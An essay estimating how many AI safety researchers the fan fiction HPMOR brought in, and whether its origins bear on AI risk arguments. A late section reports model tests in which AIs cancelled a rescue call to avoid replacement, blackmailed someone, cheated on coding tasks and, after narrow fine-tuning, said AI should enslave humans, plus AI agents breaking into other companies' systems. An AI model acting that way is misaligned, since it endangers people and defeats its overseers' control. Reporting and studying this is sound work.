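That figure includes people building AI as well as people trying to make it safe. Most users also hadn't adopted Yudkowsky's main worry. When asked which catastrophe was most likely, 16.2% chose AI, while 20.6% chose an engineered pandemic and 15.8% nuclear war.

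Many of HPMOR's recruits were too young to have careers yet. One user wondered whether the story had been a waste of Yudkowsky's time, and compared the 2012 survey respondents who had found the forum through it with the rest. The HPMOR group was four years younger on average, at 24.5, and 52% of them were students, compared with 37% of the others. They also contributed less to the forum. He joked that Yudkowsky was successfully corrupting the youth, but that it wasn't clear they were contributing much yet. Someone who was 24 in 2012 is in their late thirties now, so a survey from 2012 or 2014 is a poor guide to what these people eventually did.

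The 2012 survey also offers a rough check on the claim that HPMOR teaches people to reason. It included four questions from CFAR on common mistakes, such as trusting a small sample too much. People who had come through the story got 64% right, compared with 74% for those who had followed Yudkowsky from his earlier blog and 66% for everyone else. Nobody tested the story's readers before they read it, so HPMOR may have improved their reasoning to the level of other newcomers. But the result doesn't support the idea that they arrived as unusually good thinkers.

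The surveys help answer the question that Rose's comparison left open. If about a quarter of the people who came to LessWrong came through HPMOR, the same share of the 20 to 40 people in the Open Philanthropy survey would be 5 to 10. The story might have brought in a larger share of this select group, and if it brought in half, the upper figure would be 20. A fair estimate is therefore that HPMOR first introduced between 5 and 20 of the 217 people in the survey, or 2% to 9%.

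### Effective altruists and the figure of five percent

The surveys of effective altruists are larger and less selective. Anyone who considers themselves part of the movement can take one, including people who give to malaria charities and have no interest in AI.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. HPMOR wasn't one of the options, so its readers had to choose another, often LessWrong. About 157 people (8.2%) chose LessWrong. If a quarter of them had found the forum through HPMOR, the story had introduced around 40 respondents, or 2% of the total. This is a guess, since the one-quarter figure is from 2014 and these people may have joined years later, but it agrees with the lower end of the estimate for Open Philanthropy's group.

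The results of such a survey depend on who hears about it. A quarter of the 2020 respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When the analysts excluded them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%. The figures for LessWrong and HPMOR have the same problem, since a rationalist who dislikes effective altruism or has lost touch with it may never see the survey.

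*EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, had more than 3,500 respondents. It reports that HPMOR was the book people mentioned most often after Singer's books and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Singer's books were far ahead of all the others.

404 Media's article on Emmett Shear gave a figure of five percent for effective altruists who came in through HPMOR, but this is a share of those who arrived through books, not of all effective altruists. In 2022, books, articles and blog posts together had introduced 13.1% of survey respondents, and five percent of even that whole group would be less than 0.7% of everyone surveyed. The true share is higher, because people who found HPMOR first and LessWrong second often gave LessWrong as their answer and so aren't counted in the five percent.

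Such a percentage can represent few people. In the 2024 survey, 4.5% of the 111 respondents who named a book as their introduction to effective altruism named HPMOR. That is five people, out of well over a thousand who described how they had arrived. Others again mentioned the story under LessWrong, but LessWrong had fallen from the most common introduction in 2014 to less than a tenth of the total, while 80,000 Hours had grown to almost 16%. Most of HPMOR's effect on effective altruism, whatever its size, came early.

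### Researchers who credit the story by name

Oliver Habryka wrote in 2019 that many of the community's leading people had come to it through HPMOR, but he didn't name them. Scott Alexander's MIT students told him in private that they had come to it the same way. Named researchers who say this in public are harder to find.

Alex Turner is one of the researchers who came to AI safety after reading HPMOR. Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed him and ten others about how they had entered the field. Turner read the story at college in 2016. The following year, while working on a doctorate in AI, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that the danger was serious. He studied the mathematics on MIRI's reading list, got to know people in the field, won an internship at a Berkeley centre for AI safety in 2018, and changed both his research topic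 and his supervisor. He later joined Google DeepMind.

Turner's account partly supports the story's defenders. He read HPMOR first, and within two years he had reorganised his career around the problem its author cares about most. But the book that persuaded him about AI was *Superintelligence*, a work of academic philosophy. He might have come across it without HPMOR, because it was among the best-known books on AI and he was training to be an AI researcher.

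None of the other ten accounts mentions HPMOR. Three of the eleven researchers said that *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours. Ramana Kumar, who went to DeepMind, came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's Sequences, which he began reading about two years before the first chapter of HPMOR appeared. Ondrej Bajgar started with a long illustrated article about AI on the blog Wait But Why.

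One in eleven is 9%, the top of the range for Open Philanthropy's group, but the match is weak evidence. Nonlinear did not pick its eleven people at random, and even a random sample with that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 40%. The accounts are also only a paragraph long, and a researcher who had enjoyed HPMOR might not have thought it worth mentioning, or might have preferred not to.

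Sonia Joseph's route was more direct. She told Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) that the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders", and she had felt like one at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. After reading it at 14, she looked for Yudkowsky's other writing, which led her to his arguments about AI, then to the rationalists, and then to effective altruism. Her experience fits the claim by the novel's defenders that it reaches bright teenagers who are unlikely to be reading philosophy about superintelligence and makes them curious about its author.

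A count of recruits would include Joseph as a success, although the magazine told her story in an article about the community's harms. It would also count a reader who spent a year in AI safety the same as one who spent a career there. Alexander's figure of billions of dollars depends on people staying and doing good work, which the surveys of first encounters don't measure.

### What readers gave

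The evidence on donors is much weaker. There seems to be no public total for what readers gave in response to Yudkowsky's appeals for CFAR, and no major donor to AI safety has publicly credited HPMOR. The largest sum traceable to its fans is the 11 million rubles they paid to print it in Russian, which is impressive support for a novel but did not fund AI safety.

In 2014, 1,011 LessWrong users reported how much they had given to MIRI and CFAR. The average was $512 each, or about $517,000 in total, a substantial sum for two small nonprofits.

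Very few people gave it, though. At least three-quarters of the respondents had given nothing. The amounts varied so widely that a single person could have contributed as much as $170,000, a third of the whole. The published results don't separate people who came through HPMOR from the rest. If they had given in proportion to their numbers, their share would have been about $130,000:

$517,000 × 0.256 ≈ $132,000

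HPMOR's share of donations could have been close to nothing if the few large donors had all been reading Yudkowsky before the story existed, or as much as half if the biggest donor was a fan who arrived in 2011.

One reason to favour the lower figures is that the people who had come through HPMOR by 2012 had less money to give. They reported an average income of about $34,000, compared with $54,000 for everyone else, mainly because so many of them were students. Some may be rich by now, particularly if they went to work for an AI company, and none of these surveys would include gifts they make in the 2020s. HPMOR may have raised millions for AI safety, but no published figure shows that it did.

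### Why a first encounter isn't a recruit

Suppose a survey did find every AI safety researcher who first heard of the subject through HPMOR, and there were 100 of them. The story would have added fewer than 100 people to the field, because many of them would have heard of the subject some other way.

Suppose that each of the 100 will work in the field for 20 years, and that 60 of them would have entered it just as early without HPMOR, because a friend would have sent them a link to LessWrong or they would have read *Superintelligence*. Another 25 would have entered three years later. The remaining 15 would have become physicists or bankers instead.

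| Without HPMOR | Researchers | Years gained per person | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have come just as soon | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Would have come three years later | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Would never have come | 15 | 20 | 300 |

All 100 first heard about AI safety through HPMOR, but only 15 of them would never have entered the field without it. Another 25 would have entered three years later. The story therefore added 375 of the 2,000 years of work that the group will do, less than a fifth.

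A survey can also underestimate HPMOR's contribution. Ten more researchers might have first heard about AI from a friend and not been interested, then read HPMOR and decided that these were their sort of people. They would tell the survey that a friend had introduced them. If they would have stayed away without the story, they add another 200 years, and HPMOR's contribution rises by more than half. The years lost from people who would have joined but were put off by the story should be subtracted.

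The numbers in the example are invented, but we have some evidence about the real ones. In Open Philanthropy's survey, 13 of 217 people mentioned discovering two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and a charity evaluator, before learning that they were connected. Rose suspects the real number was much higher, because nobody had asked about it. These people already had a second way in. Many others would have found one before long, since someone who likes long arguments about the future and spends a lot of time online is likely to come across the rationalists eventually.

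In 2011 a clever 15-year-old had few ways of hearing about AI risk other than HPMOR. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Wait But Why published its article in 2015, and 80,000 Hours grew rapidly after that. A reader who found HPMOR in 2018 had many other introductions to the subject, so the story probably changed fewer lives per reader as time went on.

The story may deserve the most credit for reaching people early. Respondents to the foundation's survey had first encountered these ideas at an average age of about 21, and only 9% had done so by 16. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age for them. Joseph was 14. If a teenager chooses a computer science degree because of HPMOR and would otherwise have discovered AI safety after a history degree, the story has saved her a few years and may also have made the difference in whether she could do the work at all.

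### An estimate

It is possible to turn all this into a rough number of people who would not have joined, or only much later, without HPMOR. The story first introduced perhaps 5 to 20 of the people in Open Philanthropy's survey. Suppose that between a fifth and a half of them would otherwise have stayed away or come much later. Rose believed that the survey had reached "a substantial fraction" of all the people of the kind it was looking for. If that means between a quarter and a half, the results need multiplying by two to four. The lowest and highest combinations are

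5 × 1/5 × 2 = 2

20 × 1/2 × 4 = 40

so HPMOR had probably brought in between 2 and 40 such people by 2020. Some of them worked on pandemics or community-building, which lowers the number for AI. The survey also passed over many who had joined before 2017, when HPMOR was at its most influential, which raises it, and could plausibly double the upper figure. Readers who were still at school in 2020 would raise it further.

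The evidence supports only a rough estimate that the story brought in between a handful and several dozen people. This could be wrong, particularly at the upper end, because two of the three numbers in each line are guesses. Nobody has published evidence that would support several hundred, and zero is unlikely because the story was bringing in a quarter of LessWrong's survey respondents when the field was tiny. The range easily includes the thirty or so highly paid recruits who would account for Alexander's "few billion dollars".

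## Whether the story's role counts against the warnings

Even if every AI safety researcher had come to the field through HPMOR, that wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Whether a superintelligent AI would kill people depends on what it tries to do and whether anyone can stop it, not on what those researchers had read.

### The case for ignoring the story

An ad hominem is an attempt to refute a claim by attacking the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes three versions, and AI risk advocates have faced all three. In its example of the abusive version, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because she was arrested for hunting without a licence, though the plan may still be good. "Yudkowsky writes Harry Potter stories, so he's wrong about AI" is the same kind of argument.

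In the circumstantial form of ad hominem, people dismiss a view because it suits whoever holds it, as when they reject a factory owner's pollution figures without reading them. Critics argue this way when they say that AI companies only predict doom to make their products sound powerful. In the tu quoque ("you too") form, someone ignores a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does. People who call AI deadly but work on building it often face this argument.

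The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether a priest or a convict believes it, and whether the belief came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

Even a terrible origin rarely shows that a belief is false. Someone who settles yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will be right about half the time. To infer that a belief is false from its origin, a critic has to show that the source is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right. Klement can think of few real cases. One is teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. HPMOR would be another if reading it made people wrong about AI more often than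 right, but nobody has produced evidence that it does.

The story isn't a premise of the argument for AI risk either. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people respond more than half the time by mentioning the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He tells them that he tries not to draw conclusions from fiction. The argument for AI risk would have the same steps if HPMOR didn't exist, so a critic would still have to say which step is wrong.

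People have judged a fear like this on its merits before. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation, without needing to know what the person who raised the question liked to read, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

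### When looks should count

Cegłowski told that story to argue that people judging AI risk need another kind of check. The physicists could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody understands minds that well.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, you are convinced. This is the inside view, in which you judge only the arguments. From the outside, you would notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way the visitors speak in unison, and conclude that you are dealing with a cult. He has a personal reason for taking the outside view seriously. When he drove home at night listening to a radio show about the paranormal, he sometimes pulled over, convinced that aliens were about to abduct him. If you know that a good talker can persuade you of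 anything, being persuaded is weak evidence that a claim is true.

I think this is the best reason anyone has given for letting a group's habits count, and it doesn't depend on contempt for fan fiction. It also exposes a weakness in the eight-ball example. When a sensible person learns that a belief has no good source, they return to the probability they would have given it without that source. That probability is even for a random yes-or-no question, but normally very low for "this invention will kill everyone". If a critic could show that the warnings had no source except a fandom, people would have a good reason to stop worrying, even if the critic hadn't shown that AI is safe.

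But the outside view has to include everything visible from outside. In 2016 Cegłowski could see Nick Bostrom's book, some frightened billionaires and a strange online community. By 2026 the people warning about AI included Nobel and Turing prizewinners who did not resemble members of a cult. HPMOR is a small part of what an outsider can now see.

### Ian Duncan's reference check

Readers told Ian Duncan that his September essay about the rationalist community was one long ad hominem. He had written it after his father-in-law, a doctor at an American public hospital, texted him that a coworker had had a panic attack about AI that day and wasn't sure she should try to have children. Duncan found he couldn't explain Harry Potter fan fiction and Berkeley group houses by text without sounding unwell.

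In his October essay, Duncan answers the complaint by separating two claims that AI risk advocates make. The first is that they are the people to trust with keeping AI safe. Anyone who applies for a position of trust should expect questions about their record, which Duncan calls "a reference check". The second is that AI will very probably kill everyone, which he says he is happy to argue on the merits.

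This answer is better than most critics'. A stranger who tells you that your brakes are failing may be right whatever his past, but if he also offers to fix them, his record as a mechanic matters. David Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* rejects the textbook view that ad hominem arguments are a distinct kind of fallacy, but one can agree with Duncan without going that far. Rationalists have a similar idea called the "genetic heuristic". In a LessWrong discussion, *do we underuse the genetic heuristic*, one user wanted a name that would make clear that it concerns a speaker's reliability rather than the truth of what they say.

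The community has a poor record on safeguarding. According to Duncan, CFAR admitted that it had helped a man seem respectable when there were allegations, which it judged credible, that he had abused two former partners. It also admitted that its response had been inadequate. Duncan thinks people who couldn't build safeguards "inside their own living rooms" shouldn't write them for everyone else.

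He also doubts that oversight in the Bay Area can be independent, and offers a rough calculation. Someone who works closely with 150 people at each job and changes jobs every few years will have had about 600 colleagues after a decade. If each of those has 600 more, then

600 × 600 = 360,000

which is about the number of engineers in the whole region. Duncan admits that this ignores overlap between the circles, so the real reach is smaller and the real tangle is worse. The same sum would work for people who make accounting software, though. It is a good argument for bringing in inspectors from elsewhere, and it has little to do with rationalists.

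The fan fiction bears only slightly on the first claim. Neither complaint is about the story, and an organisation whose staff had never opened HPMOR would fail the same check if it had handled allegations of abuse badly. The story matters more as a sign of who knows whom. If people at an AI company and its outside evaluator met through the book, they should disclose it, just as they should if they had attended the same small college. Even this applies only to a minority, since most people in the field came to it some other way.

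### Duncan on the second claim

Duncan sets biography aside, as he promised, when he turns to whether AI will kill everyone. He says that nobody has a base rate for a species being destroyed by its own machines, so a figure like Evan Hubinger's "north of one in ten" is a feeling expressed as a percentage. He considers extinction by AI, like a planet-killing asteroid, terrible but too improbable to organise a civilisation around.

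His objection that Hubinger's number is a feeling is fair, but it also applies to his own claim that the risk is "too improbable." Scientists can call a giant asteroid strike improbable because they have counted asteroids. If nobody can measure the risk from AI, then nobody has shown by measurement that it is small.

Duncan is more persuasive about the community's new reputation for foresight. He moved to the Bay Area a month before the pandemic, when the best publicly available language model wrote a few coherent sentences and then became incoherent. People who expected such a program to become a god seemed like crackpots. He thinks they look prescient now because the technology has improved, not because they have become more persuasive. He compares them to people who correctly predicted in 1995 that the internet would be enormous, but were just as sure that it would bring a golden age of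 democratic debate. The comparison is good, but the advocates still made one correct prediction on a question that many sceptics got wrong.

Sceptics ask for trust too, so people can check their track records in the same way. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker both joined a debate about why language models failed at questions like how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to answer such questions correctly and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could answer them easily.

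This is a reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It doesn't refute his argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander seems to accept this distinction, since he says he will answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for opposing regulation amplified the attacks on AI safety after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. If he is right about the backlash, readers have reason to be suspicious of sudden waves of outrage, but Duncan's two claims would be no weaker or stronger.

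### Ten witnesses or one

There is one valid way to get from HPMOR to the second claim. Many people who can't follow the technical argument reason that so many clever researchers wouldn't be frightened for nothing. Klement calls this kind of reasoning "self-referential abduction", in which people conclude that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why it is held.

A critic can answer an argument from the number of believers by offering a better explanation of why they believe. Klement's example is someone who argues that the story of Jesus must be true because so many people have believed it for so long. A sceptic may reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains this better. The reply weakens the argument, though it doesn't show that Christianity is false. Likewise, the number of AI researchers who warn of the risk is weaker evidence if they all got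 the idea from one man's writing.

A made-up example shows how much difference that would make. Suppose that ten experts warn that some claim is true, and that each is twice as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false. Each warning then doubles the odds. If the ten reached their views independently, the doublings multiply:

new odds = old odds × 2¹⁰ = old odds × 1,024

If nine of them are repeating the tenth, they count as one warning, and the odds only double. The table starts from odds of 1 to 1,000, or a chance of about 0.1%.

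| Separate sources among the ten experts | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |

Someone who thought the claim had ten sources and then learned it had one should lower their estimate of its probability from about 50% to 0.2%. A discovery about a Harry Potter novel could in principle have this effect, if it showed that the experts had one source. The claim would still be more likely than it was before anyone spoke, because finding out that witnesses copied each other removes evidence for a claim without adding evidence against it.

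Philosophers disagree about whether an expert who follows another expert adds any weight to that expert's view. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice shouldn't simply count the experts on each side, because those who aren't independent add no weight. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady agreed that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denied that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason to side with Coady is that people choose whom to follow. A chemist who relies on a colleague's result has usually decided that the colleague is careful, and that decision is some evidence for the result.

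What people did after they heard the idea also matters. If ten mathematicians learn of a proof at the same lecture and each checks it, the proof has had ten checks. Similarly, AI researchers who first heard of the danger from Yudkowsky are copying him only if they took his word for it.

### The smokescreen theory

SE Gyges thinks there is essentially one source, Yudkowsky's circle, and that everyone else in AI safety serves as its smokescreen. Gyges's October essay is ruder than Duncan's, but it offers evidence.

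Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Altman also credited him with helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and said he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky and Elon Musk both attended a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an effective altruism event in California that August. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December.

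In an earlier thread on Bluesky, Gyges (2026) also names Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In 2013 the blog of Yudkowsky's institute described Amodei as a member of the effective altruism community and showed him arguing with Yudkowsky about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paper clips. Gyges says the same institute popularised the phrase "AI alignment". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", also attended Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 meeting with Yudkowsky about whether AI endangers humanity.

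Gyges also says that people Yudkowsky influenced tend to deny his influence, and that core members of the movement call themselves "rationalist adjacent". Some evidence from the other side supports this. For example, Scott Alexander's MIT students credited HPMOR only in private.

This evidence shows that Yudkowsky influenced the people who run the leading AI companies, so when the heads of three companies say that AI could be catastrophic, their warnings shouldn't be counted as independent. But most of the evidence is about why people started building AI, which is what Altman was thanking Yudkowsky for. Likewise, an investor who funded DeepMind wasn't giving an opinion on whether AI would kill everyone.

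The Puerto Rico conference is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending a weekend with Yudkowsky evidently doesn't make people agree with him. The schedule that Gyges reproduces also lists Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, both eminent AI researchers long before HPMOR existed. Sutton has since argued that people should accept AI as their successor and plan for it, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's opinion.

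In the thread, Gyges attributes the fear of AI to the appeal of any doomsday cult, in which the world is about to end and only a special few can save it. Klement allows this kind of rival explanation, and it may well be true of some people in Berkeley. But to discredit the warnings as a whole, it would also have to explain why people who have never belonged to the group fear AI.

### How others came to worry

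People can come to worry about AI without Yudkowsky's influence. *AI Doomerism in 1879* describes a chapter by George Eliot in which the narrator fears that machines will outdo people at intellectual work as well as manual labour, and imagines one "for drawing the right conclusion". Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995 when Yudkowsky was 15 or 16, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded. However, none of these writers had seen a modern AI system at the time.

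Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind such systems. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He changed his mind in early 2023, while working at Google on computers that would use far less power, as brains do. He came to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains that he had underrated. Thousands of copies of the same network can train on different material, then share everything they have learned by averaging their connection strengths. People have to explain things to one another in sentences, which is very slow.

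None of that reasoning comes from Yudkowsky. Hinton then argues that a capable AI would try to get more control because control helps with almost any goal, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been saying this for years. Hinton had also discussed the subject with Bostrom in 2015. I would count him as a separate source on how powerful AI will become and how soon, but only a partly separate one on what it would do with that power.

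Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He has written that he had heard the arguments about catastrophic risk before and not taken them seriously enough. He changed his mind in the winter of 2022–23 because ChatGPT could do things he had thought were much further off. He thought about his grandson's future, and found it hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. In May 2023 he published a step-by-step argument about how an AI could escape control, stating each definition and assumption so that others could attack it.

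Bengio already knew the arguments, so he isn't as independent as someone who had never heard them. But he had strong professional reasons to dismiss them, and he did so for years before new evidence from his own field changed his mind. He seems much more likely to have checked the arguments himself than to have repeated them as a fan would.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knows the technology as well as they do and thinks the fear of extinction is misguided. Anyone who treats their warnings as evidence of the risk has to count his view as evidence against it, so advocates who cite only Hinton and Bengio are using expert opinion selectively.

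Concern is harder to dismiss as the view of one social circle when a larger group shares it. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has roots in the rationalist community, and only about 15% of the people invited replied, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, the respondents qualified by publishing papers, and it's hard to believe that a Harry Potter story secretly shaped the views of a thousand of them.

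### People in both groups

Many researchers have both expertise and a connection to Yudkowsky, so it would be unfair to put them all on one side. Evan Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. His estimate of more than one in ten should count for less than a warning fully independent of Yudkowsky's, but it should still count, because he has since spent years running experiments on language models and could have concluded that MIRI was wrong. In the example with ten experts, someone like Hubinger might multiply the odds by 1.3 instead of 2.

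Paul Christiano, who wrote a paper with Yudkowsky, published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's views in 2022. One was that Yudkowsky moves too easily from the claim that people must get a superintelligence right the first time to the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Christiano was still worried about an AI takeover, so he kept part of Yudkowsky's conclusion while rejecting several steps of the argument, which shows that he had done some checking.

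Alex Turner is the best test of whether HPMOR produces disciples, since he is the researcher who says under his own name that he read it before he changed careers. In 2024 he published "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" (x-risk means a threat to humanity's existence), an essay attacking some of the reasoning that the community had relied on for years, including the idea that training would probably produce an AI that secretly schemes against its makers. His example is awkward for anyone who thinks HPMOR produces disciples, though one person can't show how it affects its readers in general.

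### Tests of real models

Experiments depend much less than opinions on who produces them, because other people can repeat them. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen models. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call for help. Many of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was extremely artificial, and a model may have treated it as a story. But the models came from rival companies, most of which had no reason to want this result.

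A study by Jan Betley and colleagues, which appeared in early 2025 and then in Nature in January 2026, involved no dramatic scenario. They further trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, which contained nothing about people or power. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not. OpenAI's researchers then reproduced the effect with their own models, which is useful because some of Betley's team have ties to the AI safety community and a reader might suspect bias.

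These results support one step of the argument, that training can give a model aims nobody intended, but they don't show that an AI would kill everyone. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, which is evidence that such behaviour can also occur outside the laboratory. Someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky could learn all of this from the experiments and the incident reports.

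### A critique that leaves the author out

A simple way to tell whether a critic is attacking the argument or the person is to remove Yudkowsky's name and see what remains. Little of Gyges's essay would remain, but nearly all of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* would, even though Barnett and his two colleagues are as scathing as anyone about Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in Yudkowsky being wrong, but rejecting their essay for that reason would be a circumstantial ad hominem.

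Critics do complain about the stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is one, and a third of the book is a tale about an imaginary AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 about an invented company, but almost no research. Yudkowsky had warned against treating fiction as evidence, so this is a fair criticism of him, but it doesn't depend on his having written Harry Potter fan fiction.

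Barnett and colleagues' most important objection is to the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people ended up loving ice cream, which nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to be just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could work only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it is more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

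The critics also go through the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes an AI that blackmailed someone, one that cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". The book presents these as signs of alien drives, but the critics answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. One commenter on the essay said that this missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. I agree. The essay gives a good reason to drop the word "alien", but a machine more powerful than people would still be worrying if it behaved like a human blackmailer.

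The charge in the title is that the theory can accommodate anything, since an AI that behaves badly confirms it and one that behaves well may be pretending. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Another commenter replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of examples today proves little. This could be true, but then the advocates need to say which results from today's systems would count against their theory.

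The dispute over training is easier to test. Betley's experiment counts against the claim that "you do get what you train for", since nobody trained the model to say people should be enslaved. But OpenAI's researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to repair a model that had gone wrong in this way. That supports another of the critics' arguments, that engineers will make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by finding and fixing faults.

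Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that engineers can repair weak systems, but they say the repairs must already work when an AI first becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period before then in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which can resist being shut down but can't conquer the world. The review in The Argument grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but faults the book for not defending the assumptions that follow. Neither side can learn from people's reading history whether there will be such a long period, or whether people will notice the faults in time to fix them.

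## What the story has cost in credibility

Someone who sees the words "Harry Potter fan fiction" and stops reading never reaches the argument about how training shapes an AI. If many people do that, including some senators or AI researchers, HPMOR has made the warnings less effective, even if the warnings are all true. Its admirers would then have to weigh that harm against the researchers it brought in.

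### Experiments on attacking the scientist

Psychologists have measured how reading something discreditable about a scientist changes people's belief in that scientist's claims. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 college students twelve claims about medicine, energy and climate, mixed with twelve decoys. They invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that the students wouldn't already have opinions about them. In one, a Dr Martinez of the University of Oklahoma says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

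Six of the twelve claims appeared alone. Each of the other six was followed by one sentence with a different kind of criticism. The students rated the truth of each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim without the criticism. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults from an online panel.

| Criticism | What people read about Dr Martinez | Fall among students, in points (*d*) | Fall among adults, in points (*d*) |
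|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed study | He had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fraud in this study | He fabricated data on the foot powder | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fraud in the past | He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Poor education | His university had very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
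| Sloppiness | Many in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The figure *d* is the fall divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Learning that a company had paid the scientist did about as much damage as learning that the study was flawed. The two attacks on the scientist's competence did almost none, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do more harm than any purely personal attack. They suggest that trust depends on a person's ability, goodwill and integrity, and that doubts about ability may matter less than doubts about the other two.

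This looks like good news for Yudkowsky. "He left school after eighth grade and writes fan fiction" is an attack on competence. The closest equivalent in the experiment, a poor degree, lowered Dr Martinez's score by 0.07 of a point.

But Dr Martinez kept his title and his university post whatever people read about him. When Poole introduced Yudkowsky in The Spectator as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, he mentioned no other credentials, so readers had no expertise to weigh against the fan fiction. The criticisms of Dr Martinez were also plain statements of fact about claims nobody cared about. Unlike Yudkowsky, he wasn't being laughed at or asking governments to halt an industry.

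The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The fall of 0.15 among students who read about sloppiness has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the true fall could be close to zero or nearly 0.3. A study of this size would hardly detect an effect of a tenth of a point, though an effect that small could matter if millions of people read the same line of biography.

The results suggest that the fan fiction charge would hurt more as an attack on Yudkowsky's motives ("cult", or 404 Media's claim that he wrote the story "explicitly as a recruiting tool") than as an attack on his ability ("amateur"). In both experiments, people reacted far more strongly when motives were questioned.

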